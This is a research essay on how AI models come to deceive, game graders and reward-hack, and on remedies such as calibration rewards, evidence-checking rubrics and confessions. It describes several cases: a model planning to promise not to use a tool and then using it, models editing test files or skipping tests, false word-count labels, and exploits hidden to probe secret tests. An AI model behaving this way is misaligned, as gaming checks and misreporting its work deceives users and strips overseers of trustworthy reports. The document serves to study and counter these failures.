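In one example of the late checkpoint's reasoning, the model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It decided that its score probably depended on passing the tests, planned to promise not to use the tool and then use it, and called this "explicit deception". It carried out the plan without telling the user. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way. It does show that a model can represent what it is doing as deception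 and do it for the sake of a grader, although here it deceived the supervisor rather than the grader.

### Checking the measure on models with known aims

Nobody knows in advance what o3 was aiming at, so Højmark and colleagues needed models whose aims they knew. They started with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and had it act on behalf of one of three authorities (users, the grader or the leadership) in situations where the three wanted different things. They kept the cases where it did so, rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that authority looked like its own goal, and trained a new copy on the results.

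On short Python tasks, the test identified the right authority for all three copies. The copy trained to please the grader, for instance, favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. But on the other three kinds of task, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

Højmark and colleagues blame the wrong answer on the copy rather than the test. The original gpt-oss-120b already tended to favour the grader, and this copy had learned its new aim less thoroughly than the other copies. That is plausible, but if every wrong answer is blamed on the copy, no result can count against the test. Their better argument is that on every task, the copy favoured users more than the original model did. The test therefore looks more reliable for measuring changes in a model than for determining which authority the model ultimately favours.

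They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the files that tested their programs. The table gives the gap for comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over the three other authorities.

| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These results fit Redwood's earlier judgment that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention test files, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, seems to have learned something more general than how to edit them.

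Training on the documents changed the models in other ways. Afterwards, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b edited test files only 2% of the time, the same as the original gpt-oss-120b. It still cheated by other means, passing an impossible test 39% of the time against the original's 16%. The test therefore measures an altered copy, and researchers have to assume that the copy has the same aims as the model had before training on the documents.

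### Seeking approval without misleading anyone

A large grader gap is good evidence that a model aims at approval, but not that it aims to deceive. A model that switches to single quotation marks because the grader rewards them misleads nobody. Even a model that, to please the grader, claims to have a full derivation need not represent internally that the grader will believe the claim.

The gap doesn't distinguish deception from bullshit either, since Frankfurt's bullshitters also adapt what they say to what works. We can infer from the gap what the model is trying to get, but not whether its plan relies on someone believing something false.

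A better test for deception would keep what the grader rewards the same and change only how easy the grader is to fool. Suppose one copy of a model learns that the grader rewards real derivations and checks every line for them. Another copy learns that the grader rewards real derivations but reads only the closing summary. If only the second copy claims derivations that it hasn't written, the model's behaviour depends on whether the false claim would work. This test would combine Højmark and colleagues' method with Shkolnikov's idea of varying what the recipient knows.

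Some written reasoning comes close to this. In an example from OpenAI, a model on the Log Falsification task considered whether the scoring used a language model to judge how believable its report was. In another task, a model reasoned that it could lie because nobody could check its answers, but then raised the possibility that a hidden evaluation might compare them. These models seem to have represented both what a grader could detect and what it would reward. But isolated examples can't show how often such reasoning affects what a model does.

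### Signs of grader awareness in released models

Højmark and colleagues tested unreleased checkpoints of o3, and a model's behavior can change in later stages of development. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the late checkpoint of o3 followed a hint about what earns reward more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. Safety training may have reduced this tendency or made it harder to see.

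Some evidence also comes from released models. gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 33 points before anyone taught it to cheat. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by the testing organization METR, in which the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In some of these, neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading, so someone checking only the model's written reasoning would miss them.

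A model can be aware of its grader without seeking reward, just as a student can know that a teacher will mark an essay without writing it to please the teacher. Anthropic tested whether this awareness had any effect in Claude Fable 5. Simple probes of the model's activations showed that it distinguished easily exploited training environments from others. This distinction grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell.

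Thinking about the grader helped the model earn reward, but the changes in behaviour were mostly in superficial habits of style and presentation that graders encouraged. Anthropic found no dramatic increase in bad behaviour when it suppressed the representation, which was less active in ordinary use than in the relevant training environments. Most of the awareness appeared to be a passive expectation of being graded, although in some cases the model seemed to act deliberately to satisfy the grader.

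The experiment with Fable 5 suppressed the model's thoughts of a grader rather than changing them. It shows that these thoughts influenced the model's behaviour, but not whether it would have followed a grader that rewarded something the model's users and developers didn't want.

### Cheating without aiming at the grader

Reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always adds the marker `pytest.mark.skip` to difficult tests, which tells the testing program not to run them. This can raise the model's score without solving the problem, so it is reward hacking. But the model might do it automatically, without thinking about a grader. Conversely, a reward-seeker might do honest work because it believes the grader rewards honesty.

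| | No aim of pleasing the grader | Aims to please the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the score without doing the work | Skips difficult tests out of habit | Works out what the grader checks and fakes it |
| Does the work | Solves the problem for the user | Keeps a promise because the grader rewards honesty |

The missing-derivation answer belongs in the top row because the student got full credit for a derivation it hadn't given. Its column is less clear.

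The sentence about the rubric criteria could reflect an aim of pleasing the judge or a habit copied from the teacher. The student's list of headings named the parts that a good answer to that question would contain, which suggests some representation of what would earn credit, but a general habit of naming the expected parts of an answer would produce the same list.

The physics student's training gives some reason to think the student learned a habit rather than a real aim of pleasing the judge. Højmark and colleagues argue that tracking the grader is useful because it works under almost any reward. But the student faced the same judge throughout, with the same weakness for claims of completeness. A habit that exploited this weakness would have earned as much reward as the aim and been simpler to learn.

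The models that Redwood trained are a reason for caution. Like the student, they had learned to exploit one kind of check, but one of them, gpt-oss-120b, became much more sensitive to what graders reward in general. It is far larger than the student and reasons before it answers, which may have made a general aim easier to learn.

Researchers could test the student by training two copies of it on documents that state opposite facts. The first copy would be trained on documents in which graders reward statements that an answer is complete, while users want only worked steps. The second would be trained on documents in which users want those statements and graders reward only the steps. If the first copy made the statements much more often than the second, the student would count as a reward-seeker. If both made them equally often, habit would be the better explanation, provided that the student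 could recall and use information from the documents. Researchers could check this beforehand by training another copy to please graders and seeing whether the same documents changed how often it made the statements.

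## What each classification predicts outside training

Suppose a company puts the physics student to work answering customers and writing laboratory reports. No judge scores its answers any more, and most of its readers don't know what a rubric is. Whether it keeps claiming to have done things it hasn't depends on what training taught it, and the classifications predict different behavior.

| Classification | Where unsupported claims appear | If the reader can check | If someone asks directly | Other dishonesty |
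|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration (wrong credence) | On the kinds of claims it misjudges | No change | Repeats the claim | None expected |
| Miscalibration (excessive assertion) | Wherever flat statements used to pay | No change, unless errors have a stated cost | Reports its doubt | None expected |
| Bullshit | Wherever such a claim suits the occasion | May fall, if getting caught matters | Gives whatever answer suits the question | More groundless claims, little concealment |
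| Functional deception | Wherever the old cues appear | No change without retraining | No prediction | No prediction |
| Intentional deception | Wherever a false belief serves the aim, even in new settings | Falls or becomes subtler | Admits it only if that serves the aim | Likely, where it serves the same aim |

A model with wrong credences should make the same mistakes for every reader, because its errors depend on the subject. The other classifications are easier to tell apart by comparing claims the reader can check with claims the reader can't. Suppose a model's report contains two claims to which it gives a credence of 0.3, one that the reader can verify in a minute and one that nobody can verify. If the model merely words things too strongly, it should state both without hedging. If it means to mislead, it should hedge only the claim the reader can verify.

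Functional deception predicts the least, because a model's behaviour in the last two columns depends on which of the other mechanisms selection produced.

Intentional deception predicts the most. If the model made unsupported claims to fool its grader, it has no reason to make them when it thinks there is no grader, whereas a habit of making them would persist. Surprisingly, a deceiver could therefore make fewer unsupported claims in ordinary use than a bullshitter. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model may not be able to tell when nobody is grading it.

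Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* makes a related prediction about models that aim to do well in training and evaluations. They would try to do well only in ways that someone might check, so their work could look excellent but have little substance. The essay also offers two mundane explanations for the same pattern. A model may never have learned to do well at things that are hard to score, or it may not try very hard at them. Researchers could help separate these explanations by picking a section of a report at random and telling the model that someone will check it. A model that aims at the grade should do better on that section, while one that lacks the skill should do about equally badly on all of them.

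### Insecure code and the security course

Researchers have learned most about the last column, because of a 2025 result. Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. They called this "emergent misalignment". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected and 6% on 48 that they preregistered. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a minimum that excludes gibberish.

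The control matters more for classification. When Betley and colleagues presented nearly identical vulnerable code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it.

Nadaf contrasts two explanations for why training on a narrow task changes behaviour more broadly. On the inference account, the model takes the bad work it is trained on as evidence about the kind of author it is meant to be, and its revised picture of that author affects its behaviour on every topic. On the accumulation account, the changes that help with the narrow task also disturb other behaviour as a by-product.

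Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter model read the same text twice, once attributed to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and recorded how its activations differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing them throughout a later fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of directions had no effect. Adding the differences to the original model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

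This favours the inference account, with two reservations. The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have blocked more than a picture of the author. And when Nadaf repeated the comparison of insecure and educational code on this model, the educational versions gave 4.5% to 8.0% misaligned answers and the insecure versions 1.8% to 5.2%, so the security-course control doesn't seem to work on every model.

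### Permission to cheat

Reward hacking can spread in a similar way. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported broad misbehaviour in a model that had learned to hack its rewards in production reinforcement learning. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable reduced the spread by 75% to 90%, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026). An observer would call the rewarded act reward hacking with or without that instruction, so the label can't explain the difference in spread.

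The technique is called inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Inoculation Prompting* with a model trained on Spanish answers written in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. If every training prompt begins with "You always speak in Spanish" and the researchers remove that line after training, the model answers new questions in English but still often in capitals.

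They then tried it on GPT-4.1 with three kinds of data that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and odd artistic tastes, such as out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour in all three. The models still showed the narrow behaviour when tested without the prompt. A placebo prompt, which only described a model that writes code for users, didn't help.

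This prompt tells the model that it is evil rather than giving it permission. That is nearly the opposite of presenting the code as teaching material, yet both limit the spread. Tan and colleagues suggest that without the prompt, the model's character shifts to match the malice it detects in the examples, whereas the prompt already accounts for that malice. More generally, they think that a prompt which makes the examples less surprising reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour everywhere.

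Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. During training, they asked models for code that passes the supplied tests but fails on other inputs, and they made similar requests in three other settings. The models learned less of the unwanted behaviour. Prompts that elicited more of this behaviour before training also protected better against learning it.

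These experiments suggest that how far the behavior spreads depends on how the model interprets what it is learning to do. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* gives a reason to expect this, which is that training determines a model's motives less than its actions. The student could see the claim to have covered the full derivation as a formality that the marking scheme requires, or as a trick on a careless judge. The claim earns the same score either way, but seeing it as a trick may teach the student much more about how to treat people.

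However, nobody measured the construal directly, and the recorder solos are a problem for any purely moral version of it. Liking bad music is harmless, so if the model perceived malice there, its construal was very different from ours. The protection is also incomplete. Tan and colleagues brought the misbehaviour back with ordinary prompts, even one about writing secure code, and *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) warns that the unwanted behaviour can appear under unrelated prompts.

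### Does dishonesty spread too?

A model can praise dictators without lying. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether bad training data also makes models contradict their own beliefs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on correct, subtly wrong or severely wrong examples in three subjects, then gave it the MASK honesty test and DeceptionBench, which counts a response as deceptive if the model's reasoning agrees with its belief but its final answer doesn't. The table gives the deception rate on DeceptionBench, which was 26.9% before this training.

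| Subject | Correct examples | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Maths | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Medicine | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |

On the part of MASK that asks for facts, honesty was 34.3 after training on wrong maths and 56.9 after training on correct maths. For wrong and correct medicine, the scores were 38.0 and 55.1 respectively. But wrong maths had the opposite effect on the disinformation questions.

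Hu and colleagues also mixed small amounts of bad medical advice into ordinary training data. A 1% share lowered the MASK honesty score by 25% in Qwen2.5-7B, relative to the original model, but by only 8% in Llama. On DeceptionBench, Llama's rate was 25.7% with no bad data, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. These changes are hard to interpret as a dose effect because the rate didn't move consistently in one direction as the share of bad data increased.

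Their last experiment is the closest to grader-pleasing. Llama acted as a therapist for users played by GPT-4o-mini. The users rated its replies, and the researchers trained Llama on the highest-rated conversations. Some users were "biased", meaning they wanted support for a harmful idea. In one scenario, an office worker with a history of alcoholism feels a strong urge to start binge drinking again. The deception rate was 27.9% when no users were biased, 30.5% when 10% were, 28.8% when 20% were, 33.5% when half were and 36.5% when all were.

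The 10% figure that Hu and colleagues emphasize is weak evidence. Their percentages fit a test of roughly 180 cases, so the increase from 27.9% to 30.5% amounts to four or five more deceptive answers. The rise when at least half the users are biased is more convincing. It suggests that a model that learns to please users by agreeing with them may also become somewhat more deceptive elsewhere. That would be evidence against treating the original behaviour as a self-contained error of judgement.

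A model can become more honest about facts and still misbehave in other ways. In an experiment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), risky financial advice lowered Llama-3.3-70B's MASK honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2% and raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Adjusting its activations towards honesty raised the MASK score to 79.4%, but 24.2% of its answers were still misaligned.

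Good traits also spread beyond the training that taught them. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on good traits, such as truthfulness under pressure, into a broader reinforcement learning run. The model then did better on dozens of separate evaluations, including tests of reward hacking and deception.

### Falsehoods that the model does or doesn't believe

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) varied whether the model knew that its training answers were wrong, which none of the experiments so far did. It used harmless falsehoods about maths, trivia, cooking and sports. The researchers asked a model for incorrect answers and had it rewrite each one three times to make it worse. Another model rated the answers from nearly correct to nonsensical, and the researchers sorted them into five groups and trained Qwen3.6-27B on each.

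In maths, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. In all four subjects, the less the model believed the answers before it was trained on them, the more misaligned it became. After training, it wrote wrong answers but still assigned a higher probability to the right ones on multiple-choice questions.

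Absurdity could also be the cause, because the least believable answers were also the most absurd. A second experiment controlled for this better by comparing two ways of training the model on the same falsehood. The researchers chose 12 recent news events about which the model strongly favoured the truth, and produced two sets of false training examples for each. They produced one set with an instruction to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false, and the other with a description of a world in which the outcome was true, including its consequences. They removed the instruction and the description before training, so the model was trained only on the resulting questions and answers.

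The believable version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among the less believable versions, misalignment rose with how strongly the model still represented the truth after training, measured by a probe of its activations (r = 0.96 on the questions from Betley and colleagues). This matches the prediction in the table's last column, because a model that repeats a falsehood it has come to believe is making an innocent error, while one that repeats a claim it disbelieves is practising something closer to lying.

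The two sets of examples also differ in wording, enough that a simple word count could distinguish them, so the model may have responded to the wording. Even when the probe measured equal belief in the truth, misalignment rose more slowly with the believable set, so belief isn't the whole explanation. The less misaligned model isn't obviously better, since it states the same falsehood and can no longer recognize it as false.

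*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on subtly or obviously wrong advice, but not after training on correct advice. The study varied how easy the errors were to spot, not whether the speaker cared about them, so it has no separate condition for careless fabrication. No published experiment appears to compare innocent errors, careless fabrication and knowing falsehood directly.

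Such an experiment could use invented people, whose birthdays would not be in any model's existing training data. Researchers would first train copies of one model on the same number of documents about these people, varying the information about birthdays between copies. They would then train each copy on answers to the same questions.

| What the copy represents | What the documents give | Training answers |
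|---|---|---|
| Innocent error | The wrong dates, as fact | Wrong dates |
| Guessing in ignorance | No dates | Wrong dates |
| Careless fabrication | The right dates | Right or wrong at random |
| Knowing falsehood | The right dates | Wrong dates |
| Honest control | The right dates | Right dates |

Three of the copies would train on the same wrong answers, so any difference in their later behavior would have to come from what they knew. The careless copy needs mixed answers so that what it asserts doesn't depend on what it knows. If it turned out to be dishonest in as wide a range of situations as the knowing copy, distinguishing bullshit from deception would help little in predicting harm outside training. The distinction would help a great deal if the careless copy behaved like the innocent one.

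### Why varied training may matter

Those comparisons concern a single kind of training. Models in commercial development learn from many tasks and graders, which may affect whether they learn a local habit or a general aim. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) describes mathematically the pressures that make traits more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

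An invented calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each environment has its own trick that earns full reward, while working out what the grader wants earns full reward everywhere. At first, each trick is 1,000 times as common in its environment as the general strategy. Every training step makes the strategies that earned reward 1% more common. Steps in one environment help its trick and the general strategy equally, but steps in the others help only the general strategy. With 1,000 steps divided equally among k environments, the general strategy gains on each trick by a factor of

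1.01^(1,000 × (1 − 1/k))

| Environments | Steps in other environments | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Trick 1,000 times as common |
| 2 | 500 | Trick 7 times as common |
| 4 | 750 | General strategy 1.7 times as common |
| 10 | 900 | General strategy 7.7 times as common |

The result depends on the assumption that a strategy rewarded in one environment becomes more common in all of them. *Physics of RL* analyses an earlier toy model of the same idea and finds that reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, provided the environments are varied enough.

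Variety here means variety in what earns the reward, so the physics student's different questions add little of it when one judge marked them all. A general aim would be more useful to a model trained with many graders that have different weaknesses, and that model should show a larger grader gap.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In December 2026, vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* took the test Højmark and colleagues had run on o3 and applied it to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The increase in reward-seeking didn't replicate.

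### Whether the label adds anything

A sceptic can argue that generalization depends on the details of training and that words like "deception" add nothing once those details are known. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) comes close to this view. It reports that the trained model's answers tended to be more "evil" when the question was closer to the training examples in the original model's activations. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The format of the examples made a large difference, and no single direction of misalignment carried over from one model to another. This fits poorly with the shared structure that Nadaf found, though Nadaf studied only one model.

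Some of the apparent spread may not be misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that any narrow training, even on secure code, can degrade a model's behaviour, so it counts only the extra misbehaviour that insecure code causes. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that part of the effect may be forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model had learned about behaving well. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that reported rates depend on the dataset, model and training setup, which makes rates from different studies hard to compare.

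Even simple agents generalize in ways that a moral label wouldn't predict. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on over 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in more than 250 new environments. Salient features largely determined what the agents did. For the physics student, the salient feature might be a row of confident headings. It would then use such headings in laboratory reports too, whether we classified its behavior as deception, bullshit or miscalibration.

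The sceptic is right that the name doesn't affect what the model learns, since no training update contains it. But anyone predicting a model's behaviour still has to choose what to measure. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026), Jan Betley, who led the insecure-code study, argues that researchers should judge their vocabulary by whether it helps them understand, predict and align models. By that standard, "deception" is a useful term if it leads them to measure something that similarity to the training examples doesn't capture, such as whether the model disbelieves what it is learning to assert.

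Villegas-Suarez and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of their false-fact datasets, though it flagged most examples of openly harmful advice. A check for traits such as dishonesty in the model's activations gave similar scores to the believable and unbelievable versions. Neither method predicted which version would cause more misalignment, but how much the model still believed the truth after training predicted this fairly well. A fairer test would predict misbehaviour on each new question from its distance to the training examples, then add the model's credence in what it had learned to assert and measure how much the prediction improved.

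## Which remedy each classification recommends

When a developer finds the physics student claiming to have written derivations that it hasn't, each classification suggests a different remedy, and each remedy relies on an assumption that may be false.

| Classification | Remedy | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Reward accurate confidence, or give credit for not answering | The grader knows which answers are right |
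| Bullshit | Give credit only for evidence | The grader can recognize the evidence |
| Functional deception | Stop misleading claims from paying | Someone can find what the grader falls for |
| Intentional deception | Reward admissions of fault separately | The model knows what it did |

### Paying for honest confidence

The simplest remedy for overconfidence is to score "I don't know" higher than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues penalize wrong answers, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above a stated threshold. Giving some credit for abstaining has the same effect. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.6, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 0.6.

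Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, let the model answer every question but make it state how confident it is. Their reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, while one given with 10% confidence scores −0.01.

If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its average reward is highest when it reports confidence q = p, and that average is p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty for bad confidence lacks this second property. A model that honestly reported 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so it could do better by giving an answer it knew was wrong and reporting zero confidence, which scores 0.

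Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs so that the model would often lack information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
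| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question it trained on, though accuracy fell by about one point. On other kinds of questions it halved the error to 0.21, which is still large. Asking the model trained on the ordinary reward to think about its uncertainty only reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

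Training on maths gave a similar result, with accuracy of 72.7% against 72.9% and calibration error of 0.10 against 0.26. A variant that first imitated examples of reasoning about uncertainty was even better calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

These are good results for questions with an answer key, which the physics student's tasks didn't have.

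### Penalties that fall on the wrong claims

If the grader can't recognize wrong answers, a penalty meant for wrong answers will instead fall on answers that look wrong. The table shows an invented grader that judges mostly by appearance. An accepted claim earns 1 point, and a rejected one loses 0, 3 or 9 points.

| Claim | Chance of rejection | No penalty | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
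| True and familiar | 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| True but surprising | 40% | 0.6 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| False and clumsy | 70% | 0.3 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| False but polished | 10% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty of 3 discourages both the clumsy falsehood and the surprising truth. With a penalty of 9, the familiar truth also scores worse than saying nothing, and only the polished falsehood doesn't lose points on average.

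Changing the size of the penalty would not fix this. If an accepted claim earns 1 point and a rejected claim loses k points, a claim with rejection rate r earns 1 − (1 + k)r on average. The claim least likely to be rejected therefore scores highest whatever the value of k, which only affects how many other claims are worth making.

The calibration reward fails in the same way, because the model maximizes it by reporting the chance that the grader will accept the claim. Here that means reporting 90% confidence in the polished falsehood and 60% in the surprising truth. If the same grader then measured the model's calibration, the error would be zero.

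Credit for abstaining doesn't help much either if the grader accepts true and false claims at the same rate. Suppose it accepts 80% of both. The model then scores highest by claiming everything if abstaining earns less than 0.8, and by claiming nothing if it earns more.

### Graders that require evidence

When a model's claims don't depend on the facts, more accurate credences won't help unless something also makes the model base its claims on them. A grader can at least refuse credit for claims that lack supporting content.

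Ordinary graders are bad at this. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training and had GPT-5.5 remove everything that satisfied a particular criterion but keep the generic statements. As a control, GPT-5.5 removed generic statements and kept the required content.

| Grader | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without generic statements |
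|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

If GPT-5.5 made the deletions properly, removing the content lowered one grader's rate of credit by only 11 points more than removing generic statements did, and the other grader's by only 25 points more. Training a model against either grader would therefore give it little reward for supplying the content.

Fan and Yoon would have the judge give each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so a missing derivation should earn nothing, however confidently the answer claims to include one. But the same judge gives all three scores, so it could wrongly conclude that the derivation is there each time.

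Two other parts of the method don't rely as heavily on the judge's impression. In the first, a small model tries to answer multiple-choice questions using only the trained model's response, and an assurance that the response is complete won't help it answer them. In the second, training prompts come in pairs that differ in one relevant fact, such as a patient's age, and each version has its own rubric. An answer that ignores the patient's age should lose credit on at least one rubric. The pairs directly target indifference to truth because they reward the model for changing its answer when the facts change.

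In tests on medical tasks, removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.22 points on difficult health conversations (from 13.02) and by 2.59 on dental X-ray questions (from 26.35). Preventing the rubric from adapting during training lowered the scores more, by 3.17 and 4.40 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the scores measure answer quality, not how often the answers contained unsupported claims.

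Wang and colleagues used their quotation requirement to regrade and evaluate answers, but not to train the student. A student trained against the stricter judge might learn to write text that only resembles a derivation.

Some claims are easier to check with a program. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a trained judge that can run Python code and gives no credit for a mandatory requirement if the evidence is insufficient. Such a judge could count the words in an answer that claimed to be 7,000 words long, but it would still have to judge the physics by reading.

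They also found that a grader can be good at picking the better of two answers and still be bad to train against. A competing reward model was the most accurate of its type at predicting people's preferences, but a model trained on its scores learned to claim that it had complied and became worse at following exact instructions than it was before training.

### Tasks that can't be done

Strict demands for evidence can backfire when the evidence doesn't exist. If a rubric gives credit only for a derivation, a number or a citation, a model gets none for honestly reporting that it can't supply one.

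Qin and colleagues built ImpossibleRubrics to test for this. It has 169 tasks, each with a question that the supplied documents can't answer and a certificate listing what an honest answer must and mustn't claim. In the ivermectin example, the generated rubric gave a refusal no credit on two criteria worth 30 of the 100 points, one for giving a percentage and the other for not hedging.

On 45 especially hard tasks, a model instructed to beat the rubric did so with a dishonest answer in 36% to 98% of cases, depending on which model had written the rubric. It never succeeded against rubrics based on the certificates. This result is encouraging but partly circular, since the same certificates determined which answers counted as dishonest. Certificate-based rubrics also require someone to work out beforehand that the task is impossible.

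A general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalize overclaiming helped less.

| Rubric writer | Beaten without the instruction | Beaten with it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 42% | 36% |
| Sonnet 5 | 67% | 49% |

Only Sonnet 5's improvement was statistically significant, and only before correcting for having made three comparisons.

More detailed rubrics aren't necessarily safer. Qin and colleagues wrote a deliberately poor rubric that asked for a decisive answer and penalized hedging, and the attacker beat it 64% of the time. Seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that did at least as badly. A likely reason is that the attacker can learn exactly what to make up from criteria such as "state the threshold".

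A remedy can also easily fix the problem in only one direction. An early certificate for a question about vitamin D caught unsupported claims that vitamin D reduces mortality, but accepted a flat "No, it does not reduce mortality". Qin and colleagues changed the certificate to reject both answers because the evidence was insufficient for either.

A rubric meant to reward admitting ignorance might instead reward unnecessary refusals. Qin and colleagues checked for this with 48 answerable questions. Rubrics from three models ranked the correct answer above a polished refusal and a confident error in all 144 cases. But their deliberately poor rubric also passed a version of this test, so the test would catch only gross failures.

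An experiment without an attacker showed another limit. A model that hadn't seen the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 impossible tasks. For 13 of the tasks, at least one answer was honest, and the generated rubric picked an honest one every time. For the other five, the model wrote no honest answers, so reinforcement learning would have had none to reinforce. Developers may first have to show the model how to admit that a task can't be done.

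### Rewarding the admission separately

If a model knows that its claim is false, the developer can try rewarding it for admitting this. An ordinary reward discourages such admissions because they usually lower the score. Penalizing the deception that graders detect can also teach a model to hide its deception instead of stopping.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method meant to avoid this. After answering, the model gets a separate prompt to report what it was supposed to do, whether it did each thing, and what it was unsure about. A different grader scores only the honesty of the report, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. The model can therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and get more for reporting that it cheated.

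The separation matters a lot. Suppose a false claim has already earned 1 point, and the second grader accepts an honest admission 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time.

| Arrangement | Admit | Deny |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting cancels the first reward | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| The rewards are separate | 1.9 | 1.5 |

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty will usually earn more reward under the second arrangement because admissions are easy to check. A model that rigged a test can point to the line that did it. But a false report that nothing went wrong can be as hard to check as the original answer. If the grader in the example accepted 95% of false denials, denial would again earn more reward than admission. This is most likely to happen with a capable model that can identify which of its faults graders miss.

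OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI describes it, that is a share of all cases, so the share of violations the model didn't confess must be higher. If the model had broken instructions in 22% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess one violation in five.

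A more persuasive test used a grader that was bad at counting. One task asked for a letter in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the grader became worse at catching violations as training went on. The confessions became more accurate, even though an equally weak grader scored them. By the end, the model confessed to nearly all its violations.

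Confessions failed mostly when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. In those cases, its false claim would be an honest error. So confessions work best on the violations closest to deception, but can't reveal much about miscalibration.

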